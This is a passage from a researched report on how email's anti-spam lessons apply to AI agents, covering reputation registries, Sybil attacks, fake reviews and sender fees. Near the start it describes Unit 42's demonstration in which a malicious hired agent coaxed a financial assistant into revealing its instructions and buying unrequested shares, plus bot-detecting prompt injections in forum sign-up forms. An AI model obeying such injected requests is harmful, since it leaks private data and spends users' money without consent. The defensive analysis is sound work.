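Kgomo worries that better messages could make the attention problem worse, which seems right. A specific criticism of someone's own work takes longer to judge than a generic advertisement, which people can dismiss at a glance. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each of 40 such pitches a day would lose 20 minutes daily, even if every pitch was honest.

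The two agent emails that Schneier published in September give conflicting accounts of how well existing defences work. The agent that was trying to turn $4.75 into $10 said it had set up its own mail server without buying a domain, and that receiving servers had accepted six of its seven messages. It said Google and Proton had accepted its mail, but a smaller host had rejected it because the server's network address had no matching name. The accepted messages may not have reached an inbox. The other agent said its own server couldn't deliver to most providers, so it had sent its message through a relay service.

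That second agent had written to report a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. It said that 8 of the 257 sites that ask newcomers to apply had put instructions for bots into their forms. These sites were using prompt injection as a defence, since a person would skip the instruction while a naive model would follow it and reveal itself as a bot.

### Attacks through A2A and MCP

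Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack over A2A in which the victim contacts the malicious agent first, whereas spam comes from strangers who contact the victim. The victim was an AI financial assistant that could access a user's portfolio and buy shares. When the user asked for market news, the assistant delegated the task to an outside research agent that the team had built to be malicious.

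In one test, the research agent replied with harmless-looking follow-up questions. The financial assistant answered them and gradually revealed its instructions, list of tools and earlier conversation with the user. In another, the research agent presented extra steps as part of the job, and the assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. Both times the research agent also delivered the news summary, which is probably all that a user of an ordinary chat window would have seen.

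Palo Alto Networks says that this is not a flaw in A2A, and that it hasn't seen anyone use the attack outside the laboratory. Any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation is open to the same attack, and honest agents need to ask follow-up questions too. The two staged cases show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against a well-built client.

Signed Agent Cards would not help if the hired agent was dishonest or if someone had taken it over. To guard against such an agent, Palo Alto Networks recommends that the client compare each request with the user's original task, and that a person approve sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence.

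Some weaknesses in agent systems are ordinary software vulnerabilities. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that OX Security found attackers could run commands of their choice on servers with a vulnerable version of MCP. Up to 200,000 servers may have been at risk. According to Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, MCP's authentication rules have also changed four times, and older servers may not have kept up. Email had the same problem with servers that went years without an upgrade.

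Newer agents still have this problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The teams' targets included Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser and the memories that agents keep between tasks.

### What email's defences would catch

| Abuse | Closest defence in email | Likely result with agents |
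|---|---|---|
| Floods of posts or requests | Rate limits and blocklists | Works well against each source |
| The same scam link under many names | Reputation scores for links | Works if someone sees enough copies |
| Posing as another company's agent | Sender authentication | Works if the client already has the right key |
| Individually written pitches | Domain reputation and complaints | Works in part, because the texts differ |
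| Instructions inside a persuasive story | Content filters | Works poorly |
| A good agent that someone has taken over | Reputation scores | Works only after some damage |
| A hired agent that abuses the conversation | None | Fails |

The abuses near the top of the table come in bulk, which favours large companies. On Moltbook, for example, 136 accounts posted an identical command to create cryptocurrency tokens 2,411 times. But bulk abuse may become harder to spot by its wording. Li found that the bot farm's comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, but were identifiable by their timing and volume. A defence for agents would therefore have to rely more on senders' behaviour and less on matching text. Fake reviews and newly registered identities could weaken that defence as well.

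The abuses near the bottom can succeed with a single message or conversation, so handling billions of other messages gives a company less of an advantage in spotting them. The company might still notice that an agent had cheated several clients, but only if those clients found out and reported it. In Palo Alto Networks' tests, the user got the expected news and had no obvious reason to complain.

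A few missed messages can also do more harm than they do in email. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 malicious messages a month and a filter stops 99.9% of them, so ten get through. Ten spam emails would waste about a minute of a person's time. But if one of the ten messages persuades the agent to make a payment, and the agent may spend up to $2,000 at once, its owner could lose $2,000 a month. Requiring the owner's approval for any payment above $20 would cut the loss to $20 even if the filter didn't improve, and a small firm can set that limit as easily as a large one. But each approval interrupts the owner, and an agent that asks about everything saves its owner little time.

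## Whether open identity and reputation systems can resist fakes

Spending limits reduce how much an agent can lose to a dishonest stranger, but they don't help it find trustworthy ones. To find them, the agent needs a record of how others have behaved, and that record is useful only if those others can't escape it by changing their names or fill it with fake praise.

### Free names and distrust of newcomers

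*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that a network without a central authority can't rule out false identities unless its participants have roughly equal resources and coordinate closely, which is unrealistic. Suppose a network admits anyone whose computer solves a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop an hour. Someone with a hundred times the computing power can register a hundred identities in that hour. Unless everyone has to solve the puzzle at the same time, a single laptop can also register a new identity every hour. Making the puzzle harder would shut out honest laptop owners first.

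*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* lists trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks. But a central authority would have to ensure that each party gets exactly one certificate, and Douceur offered no method for doing so. Designers of open systems therefore usually try to make false identities hard to create or useless instead of impossible.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how people can cooperate when anyone can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. They concluded that newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have a good record. Suppose the owner of a translation agent can take a $20 payment and deliver nothing. If clients treat newcomers like everyone else, the owner can repeat the fraud daily under new names. If clients pay newcomers $2 less than the usual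 price for each of their first ten jobs, establishing a new name costs $20, which makes the fraud unprofitable but also costs every honest newcomer $20.

Friedman and Resnick modeled many players who meet at random, can change names and occasionally make mistakes. They proved that no stable arrangement in this model produces significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers are distrusted. Large mail providers' suspicion of new servers fits this result. It is unfair to honest newcomers but hard to avoid while names are free.

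### Domains that start out clean

Agents make new names even easier to get. MailChannels' *Cloudflare and Stripe Have an Abuse Problem* describes a service the two companies announced for agents that set up websites. After a person accepts the terms once, the agent can register a domain, pay for it and put software on it. In the same task, it can publish SPF and DKIM records, so the domain's mail passes authentication on its first day. The agent could just as easily publish a signed Agent Card on the domain.

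MailChannels calls new domains "born clean" because they have no reputation, good or bad. Criminals could always set up new domains, but it took some time and skill. Abuse reports still take hours to lead to action, and by then an agent may have finished with one domain and built another.

Stripe's default spending cap is $100 a month for each provider. MailChannels points out that this limits one account's bill, but an attacker may have fifty accounts, each spending 90% of its limit. Together those accounts could spend $4,500 a month, enough to buy 900 new identities if a domain and its hosting cost $5.

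MailChannels expects mailbox providers to respond by tightening their rules for all new senders, which would increase the burden on honest newcomers. MailChannels acknowledges that it sells protection against this kind of abuse. It doesn't report how many attacks used the new service, but its argument about cost doesn't depend on that number.

### ERC-8004's three registries

ERC-8004, the draft standard for hiring unfamiliar agents, keeps its records in three registries on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read and no single operator controls.

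The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file. The owner describes the agent in the file and can list its A2A card, its MCP address and other ways to reach it. The number is a token that its owner can transfer, so a scammer could buy an agent that already has a good record.

The reputation registry stores each piece of client feedback as a number, with optional labels for what the number measures and an optional link to a file with more detail. The client can revoke the feedback, and anyone can attach a reply, for instance to show that the agent gave a refund. A draft published by Ethereum limits scores to a range of 0 to 100 and lets a client rate an agent only with that agent's authorisation. The contracts now in use accept almost any number from any account except those of the agent's registered owner and operators. Requiring authorisation again would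 stop strangers from posting malicious ratings, but a dishonest agent could authorise its own fake clients and not the clients it had cheated.

The validation registry is the standard's main protection for high-stakes work. It lets an agent ask a validator to check a job, and the validator posts a result. The validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the right program.

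### What people registered

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xiong and colleagues, covers the standard from its launch on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 to 13 May. They collected every identity and feedback record on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. They could not test the validation registry because nobody had deployed one on those networks.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
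|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Of the 173,473 registered agents, few looked ready to work. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file, but the files were often copies. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain. Even the 3% to 15% figure may be too high, because an owner can declare a service endpoint, the address where clients would reach the agent, without running anything there.

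An empty registration isn't necessarily fake. Owners may reserve a number before they build the agent, and some platforms register agents for their users. For instance, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Still, the number of registrations is a very poor measure of how many agents are available to hire.

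### What the scores measured

The feedback would have been hard to use even if every reviewer had been honest. Some reviewers scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100, sometimes under the same label. Most of the numbers above 100 were an agent's revenue in dollars, and the registry can average all of these numbers together.

An average of unlimited numbers is also very easy to manipulate. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating can move the average to any target t if its value is

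v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

Capping ratings at 100 would stop this trick, but an attacker could post several top ratings instead. The number needed to reach a target t is

k = n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t), rounded up

An agent with 40 ratings that average 85 would need 20 perfect ones to reach 90. Most agents had few ratings, so the median agent on each blockchain needed only one perfect rating.

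Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback records included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task to show that the reviewer had used the agent. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer used by x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web requests. The others may still have used the agents they rated, since an agent may work for free or take payment another way.

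### How the study identified coordinated reviewers

A new blockchain account needs currency to pay fees, and the ledger shows which account first funded it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same account, including reviewers on different blockchains.

This method can flag innocent people. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first funds from one of the exchange's accounts without knowing one another. The study excluded smart contracts (programs that hold funds on a blockchain) as funders, but describes no such exclusion for exchanges. A platform that pays its users' first fees would create the same pattern. Tracing funds back through several transfers makes such mistakes more likely, because one busy account can connect many strangers.

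The method can also miss fakes if an attacker funds each account from a different exchange or through a smart contract. In a separate analysis of behaviour, Xiong and colleagues found that one operator on Base had used a contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. Of those accounts, 79 were never active again.

Reviewers' behaviour is better evidence than their funding alone, and it makes the finding for BNB Smart Chain convincing. Twenty reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records there, about three-quarters of the total, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. The evidence is weaker for Ethereum, where the flagged reviewers were 73.5% of all reviewers but wrote only 41.4% of the feedback. They wrote about three records each, so they could be either throwaway accounts or ordinary people who bought their currency at the same exchange.

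Coordinated reviewers may not be trying to deceive anyone. On Base, removing the flagged feedback hardly changed the typical score among agents that still had other feedback. Many of the labels concerned risk, and the flagged reviewers rated almost every kind of agent, including those with no registration file, so some of this may be automated scanning by a service with several accounts. On Ethereum, flagged reviews had raised the median score by 11 points, or 15.9 points for agents that offered a service, which looks more like paid praise. The 59.2% to 90.6% range is therefore a rough estimate of the share of reviewers who may not be independent, not the share who committed fraud. The study did not test whether anyone lost money by trusting a false score.

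### The price of 1,000 false reviews

Suppose a fraudulent travel agent needs 1,000 good reviews to win a $300 hotel booking, for which it will take the money and deliver nothing. At the median fee for posting feedback, the reviews would cost:

| | Fee for one review | Cost of 1,000 | Share of the $300 booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $0.0027 | $2.70 | 0.9% |
| BNB Smart Chain | $0.0042 | $4.20 | 1.4% |
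| Ethereum | $0.055 | $55 | 18.3% |

The attacker would also have to fund the reviewers' accounts. Even if that tripled the cost, the money from the first booking would cover the reviews on all three blockchains, and deceiving later victims would cost nothing extra.

Most payments to agents are much smaller. Among agents on Base with payments the study could attribute to them, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. At those sums, 1,000 reviews would often cost more than the fraud could earn. But a single review was enough to raise the median agent's score above 90, and the fee for that review was 1/259 of the median total.

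### Why better averages aren't enough

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry define a scale for each label, use medians, limit how much one reviewer or funder counts, and require proof of a real transaction. These changes would stop the cheapest attacks, but an attacker with enough separate accounts could still outnumber the honest reviewers.

Cairn, a reputation service for agents and tools, shows both the value and the limit of careful scoring. It starts each newcomer at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moves the score only as evidence accumulates (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, 2026). One completely negative rating lowers it to just 0.458. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so an agent can't rely on past success.

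In simulations, Cairn handled dishonest raters well as long as most raters were honest, but it failed suddenly once the dishonest share approached or passed half. On a network where identities are free, an attacker can create enough of them to reach that share. Cairn requires raters to have a key, so its protection depends partly on how its operator hands out keys.

The simulations also showed that when agents refused to deal with low-scoring agents, they stopped producing new ratings of bad agents, and detection of liars collapsed.

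A stronger defence has to start with something an attacker can't easily create. One proposal starts with a buyer's own past payments, another with a set of trusted accounts, and a third with a real person or company.

### Ratings from settled payments

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose replacing reviews with payment records. They did the research at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments. They argue partly that voluntary ratings are scarce, with fewer than 4,000 in total. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 155,000, so scarcity is less of a problem than fakes.

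Anduin rates a service by looking at who else has paid it. Suppose your agent has paid a map service $4 and now needs a weather service. Anduin finds other customers of the map service and checks which weather services they have paid. One customer has paid the map service and a certain weather service $8 each. Another has paid the same two services $1 each.

In the strictest version of Anduin, the weather service scores 4, because its score can't exceed what your agent has spent. A second version counts each customer separately, up to the $4 your agent has spent, for a score of 4 + 1 = 5. The third version, which performed best overall, lets customers share unused allowance. Two customers have a joint allowance of $8, and the first can use all of it, so the score is 8.

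An attacker can create thousands of customers and have them pay a fake weather service any amount, since the money stays with the attacker. But those payments count only up to what the same customers have paid services your agent already uses, and that money goes to someone else. In all three versions, an attacker who spends m dollars at outside services can raise the fake service's score to at most m, no matter how many identities the attacker uses.

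This guarantee assumes that your agent has never paid a service controlled by the attacker, and that no honest customer has paid the fake. A swindler who provides a real service for a month and then stops delivering would break the second assumption. A payment also shows only that someone bought a service, not that the service was good. About half of the customer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment, and some of those customers may have left because they were disappointed.

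Ramji and colleagues tested Anduin on x402 payments from 16 blockchains. They computed ratings from 90 days of data and checked whether the next new service each buyer paid was the top-rated one. They could use only 813 of the 136,646 buyers, because most either didn't return within 30 days or bought nothing from an established provider that was new to them. Anduin's best version ranked the correct service first for 22.8% of the 813, from lists averaging 381 services. A simple count of shared customers did about as well, at 23.2%, but was much cheaper to attack.

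| What the attacker wants | Cost if ratings count shared customers | Cost under Anduin's best version |
|---|---|---|
| First place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
| A place in the top 25 for all 813 | $50 | $554 |
| First place for the 79 biggest spenders | $53 | $5,490 |
| First place for the biggest spender | $1.86 | $291 |

The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days. The protection is much weaker if an agent considers several candidates. Getting into every buyer's top 25 costs 1.3% of the buyers' total spending, or about 68 cents per buyer. A fake service could then win the job with a low price or instructions hidden in its description. The biggest spender is also an attractive target, since $291 is only 2.3% of the $12,612 it had spent.

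Counting the days a customer returned, instead of the dollars it paid, raised the share of correct first choices to 25.5%. Counting days would also force an attacker to wait. Ramji and colleagues left this method out of their cost tests because they could not put a price on waiting.

A new buyer that has made no payments gets no ratings, and a new service has no rating until a customer with relevant history tries it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a curated list, which would give the list's owner some of a gatekeeper's power. The ratings themselves need no gatekeeper, because payments are public and anyone can compute the ratings from them. But public payments also reduce privacy, since a competitor can see which services an account uses, when it uses them and how much it pays. An owner who opens a new account to avoid this loses the payment history that the ratings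 depend on.

### Limits on what a trust network will authorise

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much honest agents can lose to a group of fakes, so choosing the wrong provider does less damage. In its network, each link between two agents has a capacity measured in money. A payment goes through only if the links from the buyer to the seller, directly or through other agents, have enough unused capacity.

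Suppose honest agents have two links, each with a capacity of $10, to a group of swindlers. The swindlers can create 10,000 more identities and declare unlimited trust in one another, but every payment from an honest agent still has to cross one of the two links. Honest agents can therefore have at most $20 at risk with the whole group at any moment.

A payment reserves capacity along its route, so two buyers can't rely on the same $10 at once. If the buyer reports a good result, the capacity becomes available again and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller, worth the amount paid. A bad report destroys the reserved capacity. If the buyer reports nothing before a deadline, the capacity becomes available again, but the buyer gains no new link.

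The network begins with a few accounts called TrustRoots, which the design assumes are honest. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives capacity equal to that fee from a TrustRoot. This is an explicit form of Friedman and Resnick's dues. A swindler who pays $50 to join can take at most $50 at first, and so gains nothing if the victims complain.

A patient swindler could do better by completing a hundred honest $5 jobs, gaining $500 of new capacity from satisfied buyers, and then cheating for that amount. Unreported fraud is a bigger problem, because the swindler gets the capacity back after the deadline and can use it again. As Zhang, Luo and Kate acknowledge, AgentValve limits the loss at any one moment but not the total over time.

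Attackers can also pose as buyers. They can route payments through honest agents' links and then file bad reports, which destroys capacity that others need. They first have to pay honest sellers to get into the network, and the damage is limited to a multiple of those payments, set by the longest route allowed. With routes of up to ten links, $1 of payments could destroy at most $9 of honest capacity. A buyer who leaves payments unresolved can also tie up capacity until the deadline.

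In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at its limit. Two simple policies, which trusted sellers based on the number or value of their good reports, would have authorised 10,000 times as much.

AgentValve also refuses many honest payments. Zhang, Luo and Kate built a network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. The tightest limits on routes allowed 13% of them and the loosest allowed 50%. For 44%, the network did not have enough capacity by any route. An artificial network of 8,192 agents allowed every payment under the loosest limits, so the problem might shrink as a real market grows. But every agent in that simulation had six outgoing links, and a real newcomer might have only one.

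The cost of authorising payments could also exclude people. Authorising a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum's prices, while the median payment in Anduin's data was one cent. A cheaper blockchain would help, but the system currently makes more sense for a $20 job than for a one-cent data request.

AgentValve makes trust public, because anyone can reconstruct who has paid whom and who was dissatisfied. No company has to approve each payment, and anyone can run the software that finds routes. However, whoever chooses the TrustRoots and their budgets decides where trust enters the network. Two or three TrustRoots would be gatekeepers if most newcomers depended on them.

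### Identities tied to a person or company

The third proposal attaches an agent's record to someone who can't easily be replaced. MailChannels favours AAuth, a proposed internet standard by the identity engineer Dick Hardt. Today a domain registrar, a web host and a mail service may each see a new customer with a clean record. Under AAuth, all three could see that the same agent is acting for the same person or company, which has approved the task. Each service could refuse an action that doesn't fit the task, ask for further approval, or withdraw access after abuse.

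The same idea would help the owner of an A2A agent. If a client floods a hotel's booking agent, the hotel could block the person responsible instead of one domain, and a new domain would not get around the block. The other two proposals do little against this kind of abuse because they mainly protect buyers choosing a seller, while an agent that receives requests needs a record of clients more than a record of sellers. ERC-8004 has the same gap, since clients don't need to register.

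A rule of one identity per person could still let an owner run many agents, since a business may have good reasons to run hundreds. Those agents would have to share one record, so that abuse by one counts against the rest. This would discourage owners from treating agents as disposable, but it would also punish an honest company when someone takes over one of its agents.

MailChannels does not expect AAuth to stop abuse by itself, and it reports no test of how well AAuth works. Attackers could still use stolen payment cards, pay other people to open accounts, or register companies in places with few checks. The benefit depends on how carefully someone checks each identity and what happens to an owner after a complaint.

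Whoever checks identities gains a lot of power. People without accepted documents, or in countries that an identity company doesn't serve, could be unable to run an agent that others will deal with. Allowing many identity companies would reduce any one company's control, but attackers would use the least careful one. Services might then accept only a few well-known companies. For example, a hotel's agent might accept only Google logins.

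Accountability doesn't require people to give every service their legal name. Ford and Strauss (2008) argued that anonymous accounts cause trouble because people can throw them away, not because they are anonymous. They proposed "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings where each attendee gets only one online persona, without having to reveal who they are. If a service banned that persona, the person couldn't simply make another. But attending in person is a lot to ask of someone who only wants an agent to book a hotel, and the scheme has no obvious equivalent for companies.

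One compromise is to let anyone take part but give unverified identities less influence. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a ranking system in which new identities start with little weight and gain it gradually, while agents with a verified owner or money at stake count for more from the start. The system would also audit 1% to 5% of reported dealings and reduce the influence of anyone caught lying. In the near term, a marketplace would collect the reports and compute the ranking, so it would hold much the same kind of private data that made large mail providers powerful.

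Identity rules are easiest to enforce among organisations that already share a contract. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. It lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that controls depend on. A group of hotels and travel companies could agree on what proof of identity to accept and expel members that break the rules. An agent open to everyone can't enforce rules this way because the agents that contact it don't have to belong to a group.

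## Whether charging senders can replace filtering

A charge on each message works without any record of the sender, because an abuser who takes a new name every hour still owes the same amount for the next message. Charging therefore avoids much of the trouble with free identities, provided that the charge is more than the abuser earns from the message.

### When a message pays

A sender who only wants money will keep sending as long as

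p × G > c + d

where p is the chance that a message succeeds, G is the gain from one success, c is the cost of sending one message, and d is the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught times the loss that follows). Filters lower p, and a charge raises c.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured p and G for real spam by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet. Storm's infected computers fetched their instructions through intermediate machines, and the researchers ran eight of these. They changed the links in the spam instructions passing through them, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy showed an error at checkout, and the researchers counted each attempt to pay as a sale.

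| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Result over 26 days |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that a mail server accepted | About 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |
| Value of those purchases | $2,731.88 |

One spam message in 12.4 million produced a sale, and the average sale was about $98. Revenue was therefore $7.86 per million messages, or about 0.0008 cents each. A charge of 0.001 cents per message would have exceeded that revenue, while someone who sends 100 emails a day would have paid 37 cents a year.

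The spammer's profit was even smaller. Online pharmacies usually paid advertisers 40–50% of each sale, and hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million messages, ten times what this campaign earned per million. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners sent the pharmacy spam themselves, because anyone paying that rate would have lost money.

They also warn against applying their rate to other campaigns, with good reason. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton tentatively estimate from press reports that the typical response rate to spam is 0.003%. At that rate, an advertiser paid $50 for each mortgage lead earns 0.15 cents per message, about 190 times what Storm earned per message.

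Storm's p was also low partly because of filters. Bad addresses and blocklists stopped three-quarters of the messages before a server accepted them, and Gmail let only about 7 in 100,000 into the inboxes of the researchers' test accounts. If filters kept out 99% of the messages that people would otherwise have seen, switching them off could raise the response a hundredfold. The charge needed to offset the revenue would then be about 0.08 cents. Most people could still afford that, but the charge of a thousandth of a cent would be enough only with the filters running.

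### Puzzles instead of stamps

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed requiring computing time from senders instead of money. The sender's computer would solve a puzzle that takes perhaps ten seconds, and the recipient's computer would check the answer in a hundredth of a second. They didn't want a fee because people might use email too little if a note between friends cost as much as a stamp.

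One of their puzzles is to find a square root in arithmetic that keeps only remainders. For example, the sender might have to find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Finding the answer takes some work, but checking that 6 is correct takes one multiplication, because 36 is 23 + 13. The real puzzle would use a prime about 300 digits long. Each puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient, so a spammer can't reuse one answer for a million people.

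Dwork and Naor exempted people on a recipient's list of frequent correspondents from solving puzzles. For wanted bulk mail, such as a call for conference papers, they suggested puzzles with a secret shortcut. A "pricing authority" would hold the shortcut and charge for its use, and the fees could go to the recipients. Everyone would have to accept this authority, so their version of the scheme had a gatekeeper.

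Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently and published in 1997, needs no authority. The sender computes a fixed-length digest of the recipient's address, the time and a number the sender chooses. If the digest doesn't begin with enough zero bits, the sender changes the number and tries again. Requiring 20 zero bits takes about a million attempts on average, and each extra zero bit doubles the work. The recipient can check the result by computing the digest once.

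### Why hijacked computers defeated the puzzles

Laurie and Clayton asked how hard such a puzzle would have to be, starting with a spammer who buys computers. Each machine costs at most $1 a day to run, and the spammer wants another $1 in profit. At 0.1 cents per message, a price spammers had once been able to charge, 2,000 messages a day would bring in the $2. A puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day.

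Many spammers used other people's computers, though, and so paid for neither the machine nor the electricity. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines and aimed to cut spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail. To meet that target, each machine could send only 250 messages a day, so each message would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so it would spend nearly six hours a day solving puzzles.

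In a day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.6% sent more than four times the average amount of email and would have exceeded the limit. The equivalent hourly limit would have affected 13%, because many people switch on a computer and send their mail all at once. Both figures are calculated with mailing lists, about 40% of legitimate mail, exempt from the limit.

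Adam Back replied that the calculation ignored schemes that charge only for a first contact. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this could change the numbers but thought it would add many complications. Back was already using Hashcash more modestly, to keep filters from blocking good mail rather than to refuse mail without it. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed giving puzzles only to senders whose messages a filter flagged as suspicious. Camp and Liu proposed making the puzzle depend on the sender's reputation. A commentator on CircleID replied that puzzles don't work on a network full of hijacked machines, and reported that Dwork agreed.

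These replies weaken the objection about honest senders, since most honest senders would rarely face a puzzle. But something still has to identify suspicious or unfamiliar senders, so puzzles would supplement filters and reputation records rather than replace them.

### Paying for delivery

If senders are charged real money, spammers can't use stolen computing time to cover the charge, though they could still use stolen money. In 2007 five of the largest American internet providers planned to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery of their email. Buchheit (2007), the creator of Gmail, objected in *Email blackmail is unnecessary* that this would punish non-profits, mailing lists and startups that couldn't afford the fee. He pointed out that senders with good reputations already got reliable delivery for free. eBay, for instance, had a reputation score of 98.2 out of 100 at Gmail, which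 was high enough to skip the filter.

Paid delivery also gives a mail provider an incentive to keep ordinary delivery unreliable, because businesses will then pay more for the guarantee. But Buchheit's alternative depended on a large provider too. Google didn't publish its scores, which a developer of the free filter SpamAssassin said he would love to use, so a sender could avoid the fee only by satisfying a private scoring system.

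### Cutting off the money

A defender can also reduce G, the spammer's gain, by making it hard to collect. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the message to the delivered goods. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases. In one case, an infected computer sent a Viagra advertisement that led to a website with a domain registered in Russia, running on a machine in Brazil. A bank in Azerbaijan took the payment, and the pills came from India.

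Most of these services were easy to replace. A new domain could cost under $1, and thousands of companies offered hosting. Banks were much scarcer. Three handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software in the study, and getting a new merchant account took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks involved. This would cost honest senders nothing.

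Brand owners and card networks soon tried something similar, making test purchases and then complaining to the seller's bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked sellers after they stopped using a merchant account. After complaints, the next successful purchase went through a different bank in 69% of 48 cases, compared with 45% of 185 cases without complaints. Purchases stopped altogether in 21% of cases with complaints and 18% of those without, so complaints usually moved sellers to a new bank instead of closing them down.

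Moving to a new account was expensive because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months. A seller who lost an account could lose that money, often more than $1 million. That potential loss is a large d in the inequality. The campaign against counterfeit software did more damage because it targeted every new account the sellers opened. Purchases stopped after complaints in 6 of 16 software cases, and members of a Russian-language forum reported that all the programmes had closed.

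Sellers of medicines adapted better. Some asked customers for photo identification to keep out investigators, which also drove away buyers. One advertiser said only about 10% of orders were going through. Other medicine sellers disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. Some software sellers tried Bitcoin, but it didn't work because most of their customers paid by card.

This approach also only works against abuse that needs a bank. According to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), a significant portion of spam doesn't sell anything directly. A thief who persuades an agent to transfer money doesn't need a merchant account either.

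### Tailored messages at bulk prices

Storm's spam was cheap because it used templates. A pitch about the recipient's own work used to take a person's time. If someone earning $15 an hour spends 20 minutes writing one, it costs $5, so one in four recipients has to buy a $20 research brief to cover the writing. If a model can read the recipient's website and write the pitch for half a cent, one buyer in 4,000 is enough.

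The half cent is an assumption, but the direction of the change is clear. The agent pitches Kgomo describes had the specific detail that used to suggest a person had made an effort, which recipients could treat as a rough sign of sincerity, much as a stamp showed that a letter was worth something to its sender. When that detail costs almost nothing to produce, a charge could restore some of the signal.

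### How x402 collects a payment

Email never had a convenient way to collect a cent from a stranger. The x402 protocol gives programs one. It takes its name from a response code, 402 or "Payment Required", that the web's designers reserved long ago but that few sites used. A payment has four steps, according to Fireblocks' *x402 concepts*, a guide from a digital-asset company:

1. The client requests something from a server in the usual way.
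2. The server answers with code 402 and a quote: the amount, the currency, the payment network and the address to pay.
3. The client signs a one-time authorisation for exactly that amount and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server checks the signature, collects the money and sends what the client asked for.

Circle, which issues USDC, says the server's final response includes a confirmation of payment. According to the blockchain network Polygon, the process takes only two requests and requires no account or contract. The server can check and collect the payment itself or use a "facilitator", a company that does this for sellers. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs a facilitator, says a seller can set a fixed price or have the buyer authorise a maximum and then charge only for what the job used.

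Blockchains also charge for each transaction, and the charge can exceed a very small payment. If the charge is 0.3 cents, collecting a fee of 0.1 cents loses money. Circle offers a service that combines many signed payment authorisations and settles only the net amounts. If 1,000 payments share one settlement that costs 3 cents, each payment costs 0.003 cents to settle.

An A2A agent could use x402 to charge for contact. If the hotel booking agent from earlier charges two cents per request before running its model, the sender of the junk requests pays the $1,000 a day that the hotel used to lose. The hotel doesn't have to decide which requests are junk, so a fee can replace filtering for this kind of flood.

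### A fee that stops advertising but not theft

The same fee is much less effective against messages that try to make an agent pay the attacker. The table compares one such message, tailored to its target, with a bulk advertisement. The contact fee is one cent, and the success rates are invented.

| | Bulk advertisement | Attack on an agent that can spend $2,000 | The same attack when the agent can spend only $20 |
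|---|---|---|---|
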